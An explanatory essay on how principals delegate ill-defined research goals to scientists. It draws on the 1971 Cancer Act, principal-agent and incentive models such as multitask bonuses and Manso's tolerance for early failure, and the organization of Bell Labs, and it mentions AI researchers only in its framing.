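# How organizations delegate ill-defined research goals to scientists, and whether the same methods would work for AI researchers

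## What makes a research goal hard to delegate?

Delegated research is research that one party wants and another carries out. Governments, companies and charitable foundations delegate research whenever they pay scientists, and often they cannot say exactly what they are paying for. Economists call the party that wants the work done and provides the resources the principal, and the party that does the work the agent. Writing on the subject is scattered across economics, the sociology of organizations and science policy. Now that the agent can be an AI system, or "AI researcher", a newer question is whether the methods principals developed for people will also work for AI.

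The American campaign against cancer shows the difficulty. In December 1971, *The National Cancer Act of 1971* authorized $400 million for the first fiscal year, rising to $600 million in the third, for research under the federal National Cancer Institute. Its stated purpose was to "advance the national effort against cancer", but it did not specify how many lives to save, which cancers to cure first, or by when. President Nixon had asked for something more specific. His *Statement About Proposed Legislation To Establish a National Cancer Program* (1971) called for a management group whose only goal was to cure cancer, and argued that the management abilities that had helped the country split the atom and reach the Moon should now be applied to the disease. It also relayed a warning from the experts he had consulted that biomedical research is "a notoriously unpredictable enterprise".

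A research goal is ill-defined when nobody can state in advance what would count as success, so experts may disagree about whether a result meets the goal even after seeing it. Curing cancer is an example, because the goal does not specify which cancers must be cured, in what share of patients, or for how long, and experts have disagreed for decades about what counts as success.

### A number in place of the goal

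The most frequently quoted figure suggests that the campaign worked. The Cancer Research Institute's *Cancer in 2026* (2026) puts five-year survival after diagnosis among American patients at 70% for 2015–2021, up from 49% in the mid-1970s. Five-year survival is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the principal wants. It can rise without patients living longer, because the clock starts at diagnosis. A patient whose tumour kills her in 2010 counts as a survivor if doctors found it in 2004 but not if they found it in 2007, even though she lived no longer.

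Welch, Schwartz and Woloshin tested the proxy by checking whether the cancers with the largest gains in survival also had the largest falls in mortality, meaning deaths from the disease in the whole population. They found no correlation, and textbooks adopted the conclusion that survival is misleading. Maruvka, Tang and Michor (2014), in *On the Validity of Using Increases in 5-Year Survival Rates*, repeated the comparison on American data and also found almost no correlation (−0.09). But they thought mortality was the wrong measure, because it rises when more people get the disease. Between 1975 and 2000, new cases of non-Hodgkin lymphoma in the United States rose from 11 to 20 per 100,000 people a year, and deaths rose from 5.6 to 7.9. Deaths would have reached about 10.2 if treatment had not changed. When Maruvka and colleagues divided deaths by new cases, the correlation with survival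 strengthened to −0.55.

They acknowledge that this fix also has a flaw. Better scanners find tumours that would never have killed anyone, and each such case raises the survival rate and lowers deaths per case without helping a single patient. So they repeated the analysis using only cancers whose incidence had not risen, and the link held. *Are Increasing 5-Year Survival Rates Evidence of Success Against Cancer?*, which uses American and Australian data, also finds the link after controlling for incidence. The case for the proxy now looks reasonably good, though even its defenders call it a rough approximation and prefer to use it alongside other measures.

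Mortality is closer to what Congress presumably wanted, but a principal may have to wait a long time for it to improve. The cancer death rate peaked in 1991, on the program's twentieth anniversary. The American Cancer Society (2026) reports that it has since fallen 34%, which averted 4.8 million deaths. *Cancer statistics, 2026* (2026) attributes the decline largely to the combination of less smoking, earlier detection and better treatment, so research was not the only cause.

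### What the principal cannot see

A slow and disputed measure matters more because Congress cannot watch the research and judge whether it is going well. For David Guston, a scholar of science policy, the central fact of the subject is that scientists know things about how research is going that politicians and administrators do not. *Between Politics and Science* (Guston, 2000) quotes the explorer and geologist John Wesley Powell, who told a congressional commission in 1884 that the law could not directly control scientific work because the people doing it had to keep modifying it. Powell, himself an agent, concluded that Congress should leave scientists alone.

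This gap in knowledge creates two difficulties. The first is hidden information, where the agent knows things about the work or about themselves that the principal does not. This causes problems when the principal is choosing an agent. An applicant for a cancer grant, for example, has a better idea than any official of whether the preliminary results were solid or lucky. Economists call the outcome adverse selection, a term that comes from insurers, who found that the people most eager to buy health insurance were the ones most likely to need it.

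Hidden action is effort or care that the principal cannot observe once the work is under way. Economists also call this "moral hazard", another term from insurance, where a fire policy gives its holder a reason to commit arson. A case arose in cancer research within three years of the Act. William Summerlin, of the Sloan-Kettering Institute for Cancer Research in Manhattan, had reported a possible way around the body's rejection of transplanted tissue. According to Time's *The S.K.I. Affair*, colleagues accused him in 1974 of faking results by dyeing the skin of mice that he had shown to the institute's director, Robert Good, as examples of successful skin grafts. Good could not tell what had been done to the mice by looking at them. The Spectator (1974), relying on the New York Times, reported that an animal attendant first raised the alarm with some of Summerlin's colleagues, who told Good.

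Most hidden action is less dramatic than this, and some of it may help. Guston's example is "bootstrapping", in which a scientist saves money from one project to spend on another, usually a more exploratory one. A patron with a well-defined goal could call that a breach of contract and calculate the loss. When the goal is to advance the effort against cancer, it is hard to tell whether the patron has lost anything.

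### A chain of principals and agents

Several delegations separate the citizen who wants a cure from the person who runs the experiments. Guston describes the upper part of the chain: voters choose representatives, representatives create agencies and give them tasks, and agencies pay grantees. Within the laboratory, the head delegates to postdoctoral researchers and students. Everyone between the voter and the student is an agent to those above and a principal to those below. Guston adds that grantees are agents of the legislature as well as of the agency that pays them. He had already stated the general point in *Principal-agent theory and the structure of science policy* (1996): "The problem of science policy is the problem of delegation."

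Congress tried to keep control of the cancer program. It created a President's Cancer Panel of three people who had to meet at least twelve times a year, evaluate the program annually and tell the president at once of any "delays or blockages". The National Cancer Institute's director had to submit a yearly report and a five-year plan, and a separate advisory board of 23 had to submit its own report. But an overseer can spot a delay much more easily than judge whether a line of research is leading anywhere. *How vision and leadership shaped the U.S. National Cancer Institute's 50-year journey* recounts that by 1977 the panel's first chair, Benno Schmidt, was asking Congress and the public for patience and constant support.

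Dietmar Braun, a political scientist, argued in 1993 that a string of separate pairs is too simple a picture of this arrangement. Braun and Guston (2003), in *Principal–agent theory and research policy*, summarize his alternative, a triangle of policy-makers, funding agencies and scientists. An agency needs scientists' help to do what policy-makers ask, so it grows close to them, and what happens on one side of the triangle affects the other. In the Cancer Act, for example, Congress told the institute to have research grants reviewed, as far as possible, by groups composed mainly of scientists from outside the government. The scientists, who are the agents, therefore advise the institute, their principal, on which of them to fund. Braun and Guston describe periods, especially after the Second World War, when scientists' interests captured the funding agencies, and a later period when political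 interests did, and either kind of capture makes the triangle unstable.

Barend van der Meulen modelled the relation between government and science as a simple game, which Braun and Guston also describe. The government either trusts or monitors, and the scientist either complies or does not. If the government trusts, the scientist gains by pursuing private interests. The government then does better to monitor, and a monitored scientist does better to comply. But monitoring a compliant scientist wastes money, so the government goes back to trusting. There is no pair of choices that both sides would stick to. Van der Meulen argues that both sides still have a reason to cooperate because they expect to deal with each other for years. He thinks funding agencies, peer review (judgement of proposals or papers by other researchers in the field), agreement on policy goals, and competition among scientists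 can all help keep the arrangement stable.

Some evidence suggests that it does settle down. Caswill (2003), in *Principals, agents and contracts*, studied awards made by nine public funding organizations in six countries and by one supranational funder. By Braun and Guston's account, he found that funders rarely monitored their contracts and that scientists almost never abused the freedom, partly because they wanted the next grant. This is encouraging but weaker evidence than it sounds, because funders that rarely monitor contracts will rarely detect abuse. Less reassuringly, Elizabeth Shove found that scientists in several research programs built networks, joined many programs at once and used them all for their own purposes, while neither the agency nor the program's director could do much about it. She doubted that principal-agent terms could describe this. Braun and Guston reply that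 they can, because a principal with many agents gains control only when the agents compete, and these agents were cooperating.

### Why the Moon was easier

Nixon's comparison with the Moon landing fails for a reason that the management scholar William Ouchi explained eight years later in *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms* (1979). Ouchi assumes that an organization can monitor only what its people do and what results. Monitoring behavior helps only if somebody knows which behavior leads to the result, and monitoring results helps only if somebody can measure them. These two conditions give four combinations, each with an example.

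| | The steps to the result are well understood | The steps are poorly understood |
|---|---|---|
| **Managers can measure output** | Apollo program: watch conduct or check output | Women's fashion boutique: check output |
| **Managers cannot readily measure output** | Tin can plant: watch conduct | Research laboratory: neither works |

In Ouchi's tin can plant, the process is so well understood that a supervisor who sees every worker and machine follow the prescribed steps knows the cans are good without inspecting them. The example is a slightly odd fit for the row on output that managers cannot measure, since anyone can inspect a can, but Ouchi's point is only that inspection is unnecessary.

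The boutique is the reverse. Nobody can write down what makes a good fashion buyer, so rules of conduct would be useless. But the owner can measure each buyer's sales, profit margin, stock turnover and markdowns on leftover dresses, and use those figures to correct the buyers.

Managers could have controlled Apollo either by monitoring each step or by checking the result. Engineers could specify every step to the Moon and back, and it would be clear whether the capsule had returned. Ouchi expects managers in that position to choose the cheaper method. But a single failure would have done so much harm that they could not rely on checking the result afterwards, so hundreds of ground controllers watched each step instead.

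The remaining case is the laboratory, which Ouchi imagines inside a multibillion-dollar corporation. No one can write rules that scientists could follow to a breakthrough. Success can eventually be measured, but the world may need "ten, twenty, or even fifty years" to appreciate a discovery, which is too long for a manager deciding on this year's raises. Ouchi would be wary of rewarding some scientists and discouraging others based on early signs of output, and economists have since examined this concern with formal models of incentives.

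So Nixon put cancer in the same category as Apollo when it belonged with laboratory research. *Moonshot Science* (Casadevall and Fang, 2016) argues that the Moon landings were mostly an engineering problem because they rested on seventeenth-century physics and German missile work of the 1940s, whereas scientists lacked the basic biology of cancer. The paper adds that a subject can change category as knowledge grows. AIDS looked as baffling as cancer when the first cases appeared in 1981, but decades of earlier work on retroviruses let scientists find the virus by 1983 and begin drug treatment in 1987. The first drug, zidovudine, was a compound that chemists had made in 1964 as a possible cancer treatment, and a strict audit of cancer research would have counted it as a failure.

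Casadevall and Fang apply their rule to endeavours whose outcomes they already know, which is much easier than applying it beforehand. In 1971 Nixon could point to real advances, including the discovery that more than 110 viruses cause cancer in animals, and concluded that cancer research was ready for a large infusion of money. A goal is ill-defined partly because people cannot easily tell how much of the necessary science they lack.

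### What is left for the laboratory

Ouchi based his three forms of control on two years he spent with the parts division of a large company. Its purchasing department bought about 100,000 different items a year with 22 employees, while its warehouse needed about 1,400, of whom some 150 were managers. The purchasers could rely on a market. They asked three or four manufacturers for quotes, and comparing the bids was most of the evaluation they had to do. Picking and packing in the warehouse had no such prices, so foremen enforced written rules under recognized authority, which is control by bureaucracy. The foremen's own work was subtler and harder to supervise, but the division could avoid much of that supervision by promoting only workers who already cared about the firm's aims. Ouchi calls this third form the clan.

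Clan control means directing people through selection, training and shared values when neither their conduct nor their output can be measured. A research laboratory recruits a few people whose years of schooling have taught them what good work is and made them want to do it. After that, it relies on ceremonies such as the rough questioning of newcomers in seminars, meetings of professional societies, and publication in learned journals. Ouchi argues that these ceremonies reward the attitudes likely to lead to success and remind people of the laboratory's purpose when they have no way of knowing whether they are getting closer to it.

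A market needs little more than a shared understanding that cheats will suffer for it, a bureaucracy also needs people to accept orders, and a clan needs both of these plus broad agreement on values. Because people acquire values more slowly than skills, a clan needs stable membership, and Ouchi thinks it cannot cope with high turnover or a very mixed membership. His purest examples are the rotating credit societies of Chinese and Japanese immigrants in America, which made loans too risky for any bank and left even the interest rate unspoken. They could do this because members entered only by birth. He concludes that the clan is "all but infeasible" as the main form of control in a modern organization, although he recommends something close to it for laboratories. Evaluation in a clan is also subtle and slow, so a group whose commitment weakens can drift a long way before anyone corrects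 it.

The three forms rest on a general claim that an organization must either have members whose aims are nearly the same as its own or be able to evaluate their work precisely. In Ouchi's everyday version, people who work together must either trust each other or closely monitor each other.

Ouchi argues for this claim from one company he observed and several he made up, and he says himself that real arrangements usually combine several methods. The Cancer Act, for example, combined a monitoring panel with review by scientists whom universities had trained and socialized. *Retiring the Social Contract for Science*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes a move in American science policy from trust to "collaborative assurance", in which patrons and researchers work out together how to show that the task is done. When monitoring replaces trust, Ouchi expects people to resent the measurement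 more the more obvious it is, and resentful workers to do only what they must and so need even closer watching. He was also pessimistic about the long run, arguing that growth, turnover and specialization wear away common aims, while people's growing dependence on each other's work makes it harder to tell who contributed what.

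## Why not just pay scientists for results?

Paying people for what they produce often works. *Incentives for Innovation* (Ederer and Manso) describes how windshield installers at the Safelite Glass Corporation became more productive when management replaced fixed wages with a payment per windshield. Economists explain this with a model in which the worker chooses only how hard to work, and output depends mainly on effort. Ouchi doubted that scientists could safely be rewarded for early signs of output, but he had no model of what would go wrong. Economists have since built several, each of which drops a different assumption that is true of installing windshields but not of research.

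### Paying for the part that can be counted

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts from a debate about tying schoolteachers' pay to test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of whatever was on the test. In the paper's model, an agent divides attention among several tasks, only some of which the principal can measure. The principal offers a fixed sum plus a bonus that rises with the measured output.

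Take a scientist who divides her time between writing papers, which a funder can count, and checking whether her findings are sound, which the funder cannot see. A bonus for papers gets more work out of her in total, but it also draws her away from checking. Suppose each extra hour on papers displaces half an hour of checking. If an hour of either is worth 1 to the funder, the extra hour on papers yields 1 and costs 0.5, so a modest bonus makes sense. If an hour of checking is worth 2, the gain and the loss cancel and the best bonus is zero. In general:

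best bonus = (value of an hour on papers − value of the checking it displaces) ÷ (1 + a term for risk)

The risk term grows with the noise in the measure and with the scientist's dislike of uncertain pay. Noise can therefore shrink the bonus but never remove it, while displacement can reduce it to zero even when the funder counts papers perfectly. If checking is worth more than 2 an hour, the formula gives a negative bonus, which charges the scientist for each paper. A scientist who can freely hide papers would do so to avoid the charge, so the funder would set the bonus at zero.

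Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove a more extreme result for the case where an hour on one task is as tiring as an hour on the other, and the measured task is worthless without the unmeasured one. Suppose the scientist will happily work 40 hours a week on a fixed salary, and the value of her work is her hours on papers multiplied by her hours of checking. The salary gives her no reason to prefer either task, so she splits her time as the funder asks, and 20 hours on each gives a value of 400. Any bonus for papers, however small, gives her a reason to spend all her working hours on papers, so she does no checking and her work is worth nothing.

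The case for a fixed salary rests on two doubtful assumptions. The first is that scientists will happily work 40 hours without a bonus. Economists' one-task models usually assume that nobody works without one, and if that were true of scientists, a fixed salary would buy no work. The second is that the tasks compete. If careful records make papers quicker to write, a bonus for papers will also increase checking.

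Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that an employer who pays a flat salary because the main job is hard to measure should restrict the agent's private projects more tightly, since the salary gives the agent no reason to put the main job first. Applied to scientists, this would rule out the "bootstrapping" that Guston described, in which they use savings from one grant to explore something else. But the model assumes that private projects benefit only the agent, and a scientist's side project may turn out to be the most valuable work the funder paid for.

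### Noise, delay and mixed jobs

Paying a scientist by results would be hard even if the scientist had only one task. Bengt Holmstrom argued in *Agency Costs and Innovation* (1989) that measures of innovative work are noisier than measures of routine work, so pay should depend on them less. Suppose a diligent scientist has a 10% chance of a discovery each year and a careless one has a 5% chance. After ten years, 35% of the diligent scientists have discovered nothing, while 40% of the careless ones have made at least one discovery. Payment per discovery would depend largely on luck, and people who dislike risk would want higher average pay to accept it.

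With only one task, the formula above reduces to 1 ÷ (1 + risk) for work worth 1 an hour. If risk is 0.25 for routine assays and 9 for open-ended research, the best bonus is 80% of the value produced for the assays and 10% for the research.

If the same scientist does both assays and research, an 80% bonus on assays would lead her to abandon research, so her employer has to cut it to something like 10%. In the simplest version of the model, where effort is proportional to the bonus, she then puts an eighth as much effort into assays as she would if they were her whole job. Holmstrom concluded that combining routine and innovative work in one organization weakens incentives for both, and offered this as a reason why large firms are at a disadvantage in highly innovative research.

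One remedy is to separate the jobs. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that even when two workers are identical, the employer should give one of them the tasks that are easiest to measure, with strong bonuses, and give the other the rest. A company can follow this advice by moving research out of the factory, but it cannot separate writing papers from checking that they are sound, because the person who writes a paper also decides whether to believe it.

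Neither model suits a long project well. Holmstrom and Milgrom think theirs fits best where pay covers a month, a quarter or perhaps a year of steady effort. Ederer and Manso's deeper objection is that the agent in these early models chooses once and learns nothing along the way.

### Trying something new

*Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) includes learning in its model. An agent works for two periods, each ending in success or failure. In each period she can use a known method, try a new one or idle. Economists call repeating what already works exploitation and trying something untested exploration.

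Suppose a known method succeeds half the time. A new one has a 0.4 probability of being good, in which case it succeeds 90% of the time, and otherwise it succeeds 10% of the time. Its chance of success in the first period is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42, so anyone who looks only at that period will prefer the known method. But if the new method succeeds, the chance that it works again rises to 0.79, and the scientist should stay with it. If it fails, the chance drops to about 0.16, and she should switch to the known method. Over two periods, she can therefore expect 0.42 + 0.42 × 0.79 + 0.58 × 0.5 = 1.04 successes, against 1.00 from using the known method twice. Over three periods, she can expect 1.67 against 1.50, because she has longer to use what she learned.

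The funder sees only successes and failures, so the pay for them must make exploring worthwhile for the scientist. Suppose that she succeeds a quarter of the time even if she idles, that the known method takes 1 unit of effort per period, and that the new one takes 1.3. The known method raises her chance of success by 0.25, so a bonus of 4 per success is just enough to stop her idling (0.25 × 4 = 1). Under that bonus, over two periods, the known method gives her 4 in expected pay for 2 units of effort, a net gain of 2.00. Exploring gives her 4.16 for 2.43, a net gain of 1.73, so she chooses the known method. To make her explore, the funder would have to raise the bonus to 10.65 per success, or about 11 in total expected pay.

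Manso's best contract achieves the same thing for about 4, by paying for particular sequences of results.

| Result in period 1, then period 2 | Chance with the known method | Chance if she explores | Best payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, success | 0.25 | 0.33 | 8.62 |
| Success, failure | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Failure, success | 0.25 | 0.29 | 4 |
| Failure, failure | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0 |

Early success by itself earns nothing, because the known method is more likely to produce it. Two successes are the best evidence that she tried the new method and it worked, so the contract pays the most for them. The payment of 4 for recovering from a failure keeps her working in the second period. Two failures earn nothing, because someone who idles in both periods is the most likely to fail twice (0.75 × 0.75 = 0.56). Under this contract, exploring is worth 1.58 to her and using the known method is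 worth 1.15. Idling in the first period and then working is also worth 1.58, so the funder cannot pay less and still have her explore.

The contract tolerates early failure in that a scientist who fails first keeps her job and can still earn money, while one who succeeds first and then fails gets nothing.

Manso is better known for the stronger claim that the best contract may pay for early failure outright. It does so when the agent finds exploring unattractive enough and a first failure is stronger evidence that the agent explored than two successes are. In the example, a first failure is weaker evidence, because exploring makes it 1.16 times as likely but makes two successes 1.32 times as likely. Manso's conditions together imply that exploration can both raise the total number of successes and call for payment for failure only if the known method works more than half the time. If the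 known method works 80% of the time, and the new method has a 70% chance of always working and otherwise never works, exploring yields 1.64 successes on average, against 1.60 for the known method, and makes a first failure 1.5 times as likely. Payment for failure therefore suits a bank with a reliable way of doing business better than a laboratory where the standard approach usually fails.

Firing people after an early failure discourages idling most, but it also pushes people who would otherwise explore towards the known method. In the first example, the chance of failing in the first period is 0.75 for an idler, 0.58 for an explorer and 0.50 for someone who plays safe. When playing safe is a bigger danger than idling, Manso finds that an employer should promise to keep people on even when it would later be better off firing them. He interprets academic tenure in this way.

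The promise has to be binding, because a series of one-period contracts cannot motivate exploration here. A scientist who used the known method 68% of the time and idled for the rest would succeed in 42% of first periods, the same rate as an explorer, with about half the effort that the new method requires. Any payment based on the first period alone would therefore pay her as much, on average, as an explorer.

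Manso assumes that the principal can recognize a success at the end of each period. He also shows that if the principal sees results before the agent does, the principal must share them, because otherwise the agent cannot know when to give up on a bad method. When the goal is ill-defined, it may be years before anyone can recognize a success. The argument for patience still holds, but the principal can't pay a large reward for late success unless somebody can identify that success.

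### The lemonade stand

*Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (Ederer and Manso, 2013) tested the theory in a laboratory. Participants ran a computerized lemonade stand for 20 periods, choosing its location, the price, and the lemonade's colour and sugar and lemon content. In a letter, the previous manager recommended a decent strategy in the business district and said he had never tried anywhere else. The best strategy was to sell near the school with a different recipe and price, and participants who moved there without changing them did badly.

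Ederer and Manso randomly assigned people to one of three pay schemes for running a simulated lemonade stand over 20 periods. The most profitable place to sell was the school. Of the participants paid half the profits from all 20 periods, 40% ended up selling there, compared with 60% of those paid a fixed wage and more than 80% of those paid half the profits from only the last ten periods. Average profit per period was 96, 102 and 111 francs (the experiment's currency) respectively, even though the third scheme paid participants the least on average.

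The fixed-wage group explored, but less thoroughly. Only 55% kept careful records of their choices and profits, compared with 82% under the delayed scheme. People on the delayed scheme did not slack off during the ten unpaid periods, although a simple theory of effort predicts that they would. Presumably they kept working because what they learned then could earn them money later.

Ederer and Manso then added a threat of dismissal to the delayed scheme, ending the game after ten periods for anyone who had earned less than 800 francs. Only 45% of the participants who avoided dismissal reached the school. Paying 250 francs to anyone dismissed raised this to 65%, although the improvement is no longer statistically significant when dismissed participants are included.

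Pay schemes can also work as hints, since someone paid only for later results may guess that exploring is wise. To rule this out, the experimenters showed 70 more people both schemes, then rolled a die to assign one to each person. The delayed scheme still did better, by 69% to 39%. In a second experiment, with 30 people and known odds, the delayed scheme was less profitable for the principal when the new option had only a 5% chance of being good.

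This is good evidence that the mechanism works on people, but much weaker evidence that it works in science. The participants earned about $24 for an hour's work, saw their exact profit after every period, and had a letter telling them which options nobody had tried. The test on biologists whose funders differ in how well they tolerate failure is better evidence about science.

### Who really decides

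So far the principal chooses how to pay and the agent chooses what to do, but in practice a principal can also pick the project. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A thesis adviser may have the right to veto a student's topic. But if she knows much less about it than the student does, and their aims are similar enough, she will do better to approve whatever the student proposes. The student then has real authority without formal authority.

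In their model, the principal and the agent each spend effort investigating a set of possible projects. If the principal learns what the projects are worth, she picks her favourite. If only the agent learns this, she approves his favourite. If neither does, no project goes ahead.

The agent investigates less when he expects to be overruled. Suppose the principal's favourite project is worth 100 to her and the agent's favourite is worth 75 to her on average. Left alone, the agent finds his favourite 80% of the time, which gives her 60. Now suppose she investigates too, and learns the answer one time in five. The agent's effort is then wasted one time in five, and if his chance of finding something drops in proportion, to 64%, she gets 20 + 0.8 × 0.64 × 75 = 58.4, compared with 68 if he had worked as hard as before. That is less than she got when she did nothing, even before counting the time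 she spent. If she learned the answer half the time, she would get 65, so a little supervision can be worse than either none or a lot.

A manager would like to promise not to interfere, but once she knows which project she prefers, she will be tempted to choose it. Aghion and Tirole describe several ways to make the promise credible. She can give the agent the formal right to decide, build a reputation for leaving small matters alone, or take on so many agents that she has no time to investigate any of them closely. They also show that, in a sense, the best organizations always leave their managers overloaded.

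The model depends on the agent's favourite project being good for the principal on average. If that project might harm her, she should refuse projects she does not understand. In the model, a diligent principal can also learn exactly what each project is worth, but no amount of diligence will reveal this for an ill-defined research goal. That strengthens the case for deferring to the scientist, but it also leaves the principal unable to tell how far the scientist's aims have diverged from hers.

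### When to leave scientists free

Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008), in *Academic Freedom, Private-Sector Focus, and the Process of Innovation*, ask when it is worth letting scientists control their own research. Universities let scientists choose their own problems, while companies can direct them towards whatever pays best. Scientists value that freedom, so a company has to pay them more to give it up.

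Suppose a scientist asks 10 to work on a stage of research if she can choose her own problems, and 20 if she must follow instructions. Work on the promising line completes the stage half the time. She always works on that line if instructed to, but only 60% of the time if she chooses for herself. Early on, when many hurdles remain, completing a stage might be worth only 40. The funder then gains 0.5 × 40 − 20 = 0 on average by directing her and 0.3 × 40 − 10 = 2 by letting her choose. Near the end, when completing a stage is worth 200, the funder gains 80 by directing her and 50 by letting her choose. With these numbers, the funder should start giving directions when a completed stage becomes worth more than 50.

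A company could promise scientists freedom in exchange for a lower wage, but they would expect it to break the promise as soon as something lucrative turned up. On this account, universities are valuable partly because they can't redirect their staff. *The Public and Private Sectors in the Process of Innovation*, by Aghion, Dewatripont and colleagues, applies the model to mouse genetics, where it predicts that company researchers concentrate on late-stage projects that end in patents.

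The argument assumes that people know how far along a line of research is, and that scientists will accept lower pay in exchange for freedom. If an agent did not care about freedom, the funder would save nothing by granting it, and directing the agent's work would be better at every stage where the research was worth doing.

### The next job

Scientists on a fixed salary still have a reason to do good work, because it can lead to a better job later. Economists call this motive career concerns. Eugene Fama argued in 1980 that the labour market disciplines managers in this way even without bonuses, and Holmstrom modelled the idea in 1982.

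In the model, nobody knows how able a worker is, including the worker. Each year's output is the sum of ability, effort and luck, and employers set next year's pay by estimating ability from past output. Extra effort therefore looks partly like ability. Employers expect this effort and allow for it, so on average they estimate ability correctly. But a worker who slacks will look less able than she is, so she works to avoid that.

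If ability and luck vary equally, employers should give each earlier year's output a weight of 1/2 when setting pay for the second year, 1/3 for the third, and so on. Over a 30-year career, one more unit of output in the first year raises later pay by a total of about 3.0 units. The increase is only 0.4 for a unit produced in the twentieth year and 0.03 in the twenty-ninth. Young people therefore have strong incentives, perhaps too strong, and people near retirement have hardly any. If luck varies nine times as much as ability, as it might in research, one more unit in the first year raises later pay by only 1.4.

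Career concerns can discipline people when no contract can, because the principal never has to write down what counts as good work. But future employers must be able to recognize it. If they can count papers but cannot check soundness, the scientist faces the same temptation as under a bonus for papers, with more to gain. Career concerns can also make people cautious. In a survey that Manso cites, most financial executives said they would turn down a profitable project to avoid missing the current quarter's earnings forecast. Similarly, a young scientist whose contract is up for renewal in two years may care more about the new method's 42% chance of an early success than about anything she would learn from trying it.

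## How did Bell Labs and Xerox PARC turn loose company missions into research?

Some companies have got remarkable research from salaried scientists without paying them for results or setting a precise goal. The two best-known examples are Bell Telephone Laboratories, where physicists invented the transistor in 1947, and the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), where computer scientists built a networked personal computer in the early 1970s. Bell Labs had the broad mission of improving telephone service, but its parent company ran a telephone network and could say what was wrong with it. Xerox's chairman could not define the mission his company gave PARC.

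### Scheduled and unscheduled work

Bell Labs was the research arm of AT&T, which held a near-monopoly on American telephone service and made its own equipment through a subsidiary, Western Electric. Mervin Kelly, a physicist, became the laboratory's director of research in 1936 and its president in 1951. *Mervin Joe Kelly* (Pierce, 1975), a memoir by a long-time colleague, quotes Kelly at length on how he organized the laboratory.

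Kelly divided the technical work into three parts. One part, research and what he called fundamental development, had no schedule. Fundamental development meant learning enough about a new device for engineers to design with it. Another part, the development of specific equipment, followed a strict program from a laboratory model to a field-tested version to a final design for the factory. The third, systems engineering, had about a tenth of the scientific and technical staff and connected the other two. Its engineers decided which new equipment was worth developing, what it should do and cost, and the broad technical plan.

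This arrangement kept the ill-defined goals in one part of the organization. Managers could check development against a plan, and only the unscheduled work had to rely on what Ouchi called clan control. Kelly's example was the Nike antiaircraft missile. A planning study found that existing knowledge was good enough for everything except one area of radar, and Kelly did not start the project until researchers had closed that gap. He said military programs that mixed research with development to save time had lost time instead, though he gave no figures.

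He also wanted experienced researchers to run research. The laboratory's first four presidents all had doctorates and had done research themselves, and a separate staff managed budgets, workshops and typists so that scientists did not have to.

### How problems reached the researchers

Gilliam (2023), in *How did places like Bell Labs know how to ask the right questions?*, disputes the popular legend that Bell Labs succeeded by letting brilliant people follow their curiosity. Basic researchers made up between 7% and 18% of the headcount, depending on the year and who was counting, and most of the other staff had ordinary bosses and assigned projects. In 1998, MIT Technology Review reported an even lower share, with about 1,300 of some 24,000 employees working in research.

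Even the basic researchers got a lot of direction, but most of it came from colleagues. When John Pierce joined Bell Labs in 1936, his managers told him to do research on vacuum tubes and then left him alone, which he later called "close to cruel and unusual punishment." He learned by talking to people that engineers needed better tubes for amplifiers, and later for radar, so he worked on those. He guessed that for every person who needs more freedom, ten need more guidance.

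Researchers also had to help any engineer or scientist who asked, and Gilliam argues that these consultations gave them many of their ideas. James Fisk, another Bell Labs manager, estimated that of a thousand scientific problems, a hundred would be interesting but only one or two would be rewarding to both science and the company. He wanted scientists to find those one or two themselves, in an atmosphere that made the choice "essentially automatic."

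Systems engineers made this less dependent on luck. They knew which materials decayed, what repairs cost and where technical problems were holding up telephone service. Bell chemists, for example, developed a plastic covering for telephone cables that, according to one executive, saved more than the laboratory's research budget for that decade. Gilliam uses the case to illustrate how a scientist might never hear about a problem because the cost comes out of someone else's maintenance budget.

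With the mobile telephone, Bell Labs turned a loose aim into research questions. In 1947 two Bell engineers wrote a short memo proposing to cover the country with hexagonal cells, each with its own radio frequencies, so that distant cells could reuse the same ones. In 1966 the systems engineers Dick Frenkiel and Phil Porter took up the idea. They asked how large a cell should be (antennas were expensive), how to split a cell as customers multiplied, and how to pass a moving caller from one antenna to the next without interrupting the call. They climbed ladders around the country to count hills. After they and a third engineer, Joel Engel, concluded that the system was feasible and would be profitable, development engineers drove thousands of miles to measure radio signals.

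Engel said later that none of them were visionaries. They expected to sell the service to estate agents and to doctors who made house calls. They could break the problem into answerable questions without foreseeing how valuable the answers would be.

### The transistor

Telephone exchanges in the 1930s used mechanical relays, which were expensive to maintain. Kelly hoped to replace them with switches that had no moving parts, made from semiconductors, which conduct electricity only under certain conditions. According to Invention & Technology's *What Made Bell Labs Great*, he worried that his staff were making semiconductor devices by recipe, using copper from one particular mine because it worked best, though nobody knew why.

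So Kelly hired young physicists who had studied the new quantum theory of solids, including William Shockley from MIT. In 1938 Kelly let a small group choose their own problems within the semiconductor field. He warned his superiors in 1940 that this work would not bring immediate results. Shockley and the experimentalist Walter Brattain tried and failed to build a semiconductor amplifier before the war. During the war, researchers working on radar detectors at Bell Labs and elsewhere learned to make much purer silicon and germanium. Pierce thought nobody would have had a chance of making a transistor without those materials.

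In July 1945 Kelly made solid-state physics the main subject of physical research and set up small mixed teams. Shockley's team included the theorist John Bardeen, two experimentalists (one of them Brattain), a physical chemist, a circuit expert and two technical assistants. Shockley tried to control the current through a sliver of semiconductor by applying a voltage to a metal plate beside it, but this also failed.

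According to Riordan (2010), in *Resuscitating industrial research without monopoly money*, Shockley asked Bardeen to find out why the device did not work, and Bardeen suggested that electrons trapped on the surface were blocking the electric field. The laboratory encouraged him and Brattain to study those surface electrons as basic physics. More than a year later, in November 1947, they made an unexpected discovery that led them to the first transistor. Kelly then put another manager in charge of developing it, which left Shockley free to do research. Shockley went on to produce a sturdier version, the junction transistor.

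Kelly could have described the switch he wanted but not the steps to it, because one step was a theory explaining why an earlier idea had failed. A manager who judged the team by whether its amplifier worked would have seen no progress for about two years. Kelly's patience matches Manso's advice to tolerate early failure, although it came from his knowledge of physics and the physicists.

He followed the work closely and remembered what people had shown him a year earlier. He believed he could judge a man after a few moments' conversation, though Pierce says he was sometimes wrong. One head of research said it was easy to assess a scientist by asking whether others in the field were "thinking with his thoughts." That test works for an established scientist, but it would not have picked out Shockley's group in 1946.

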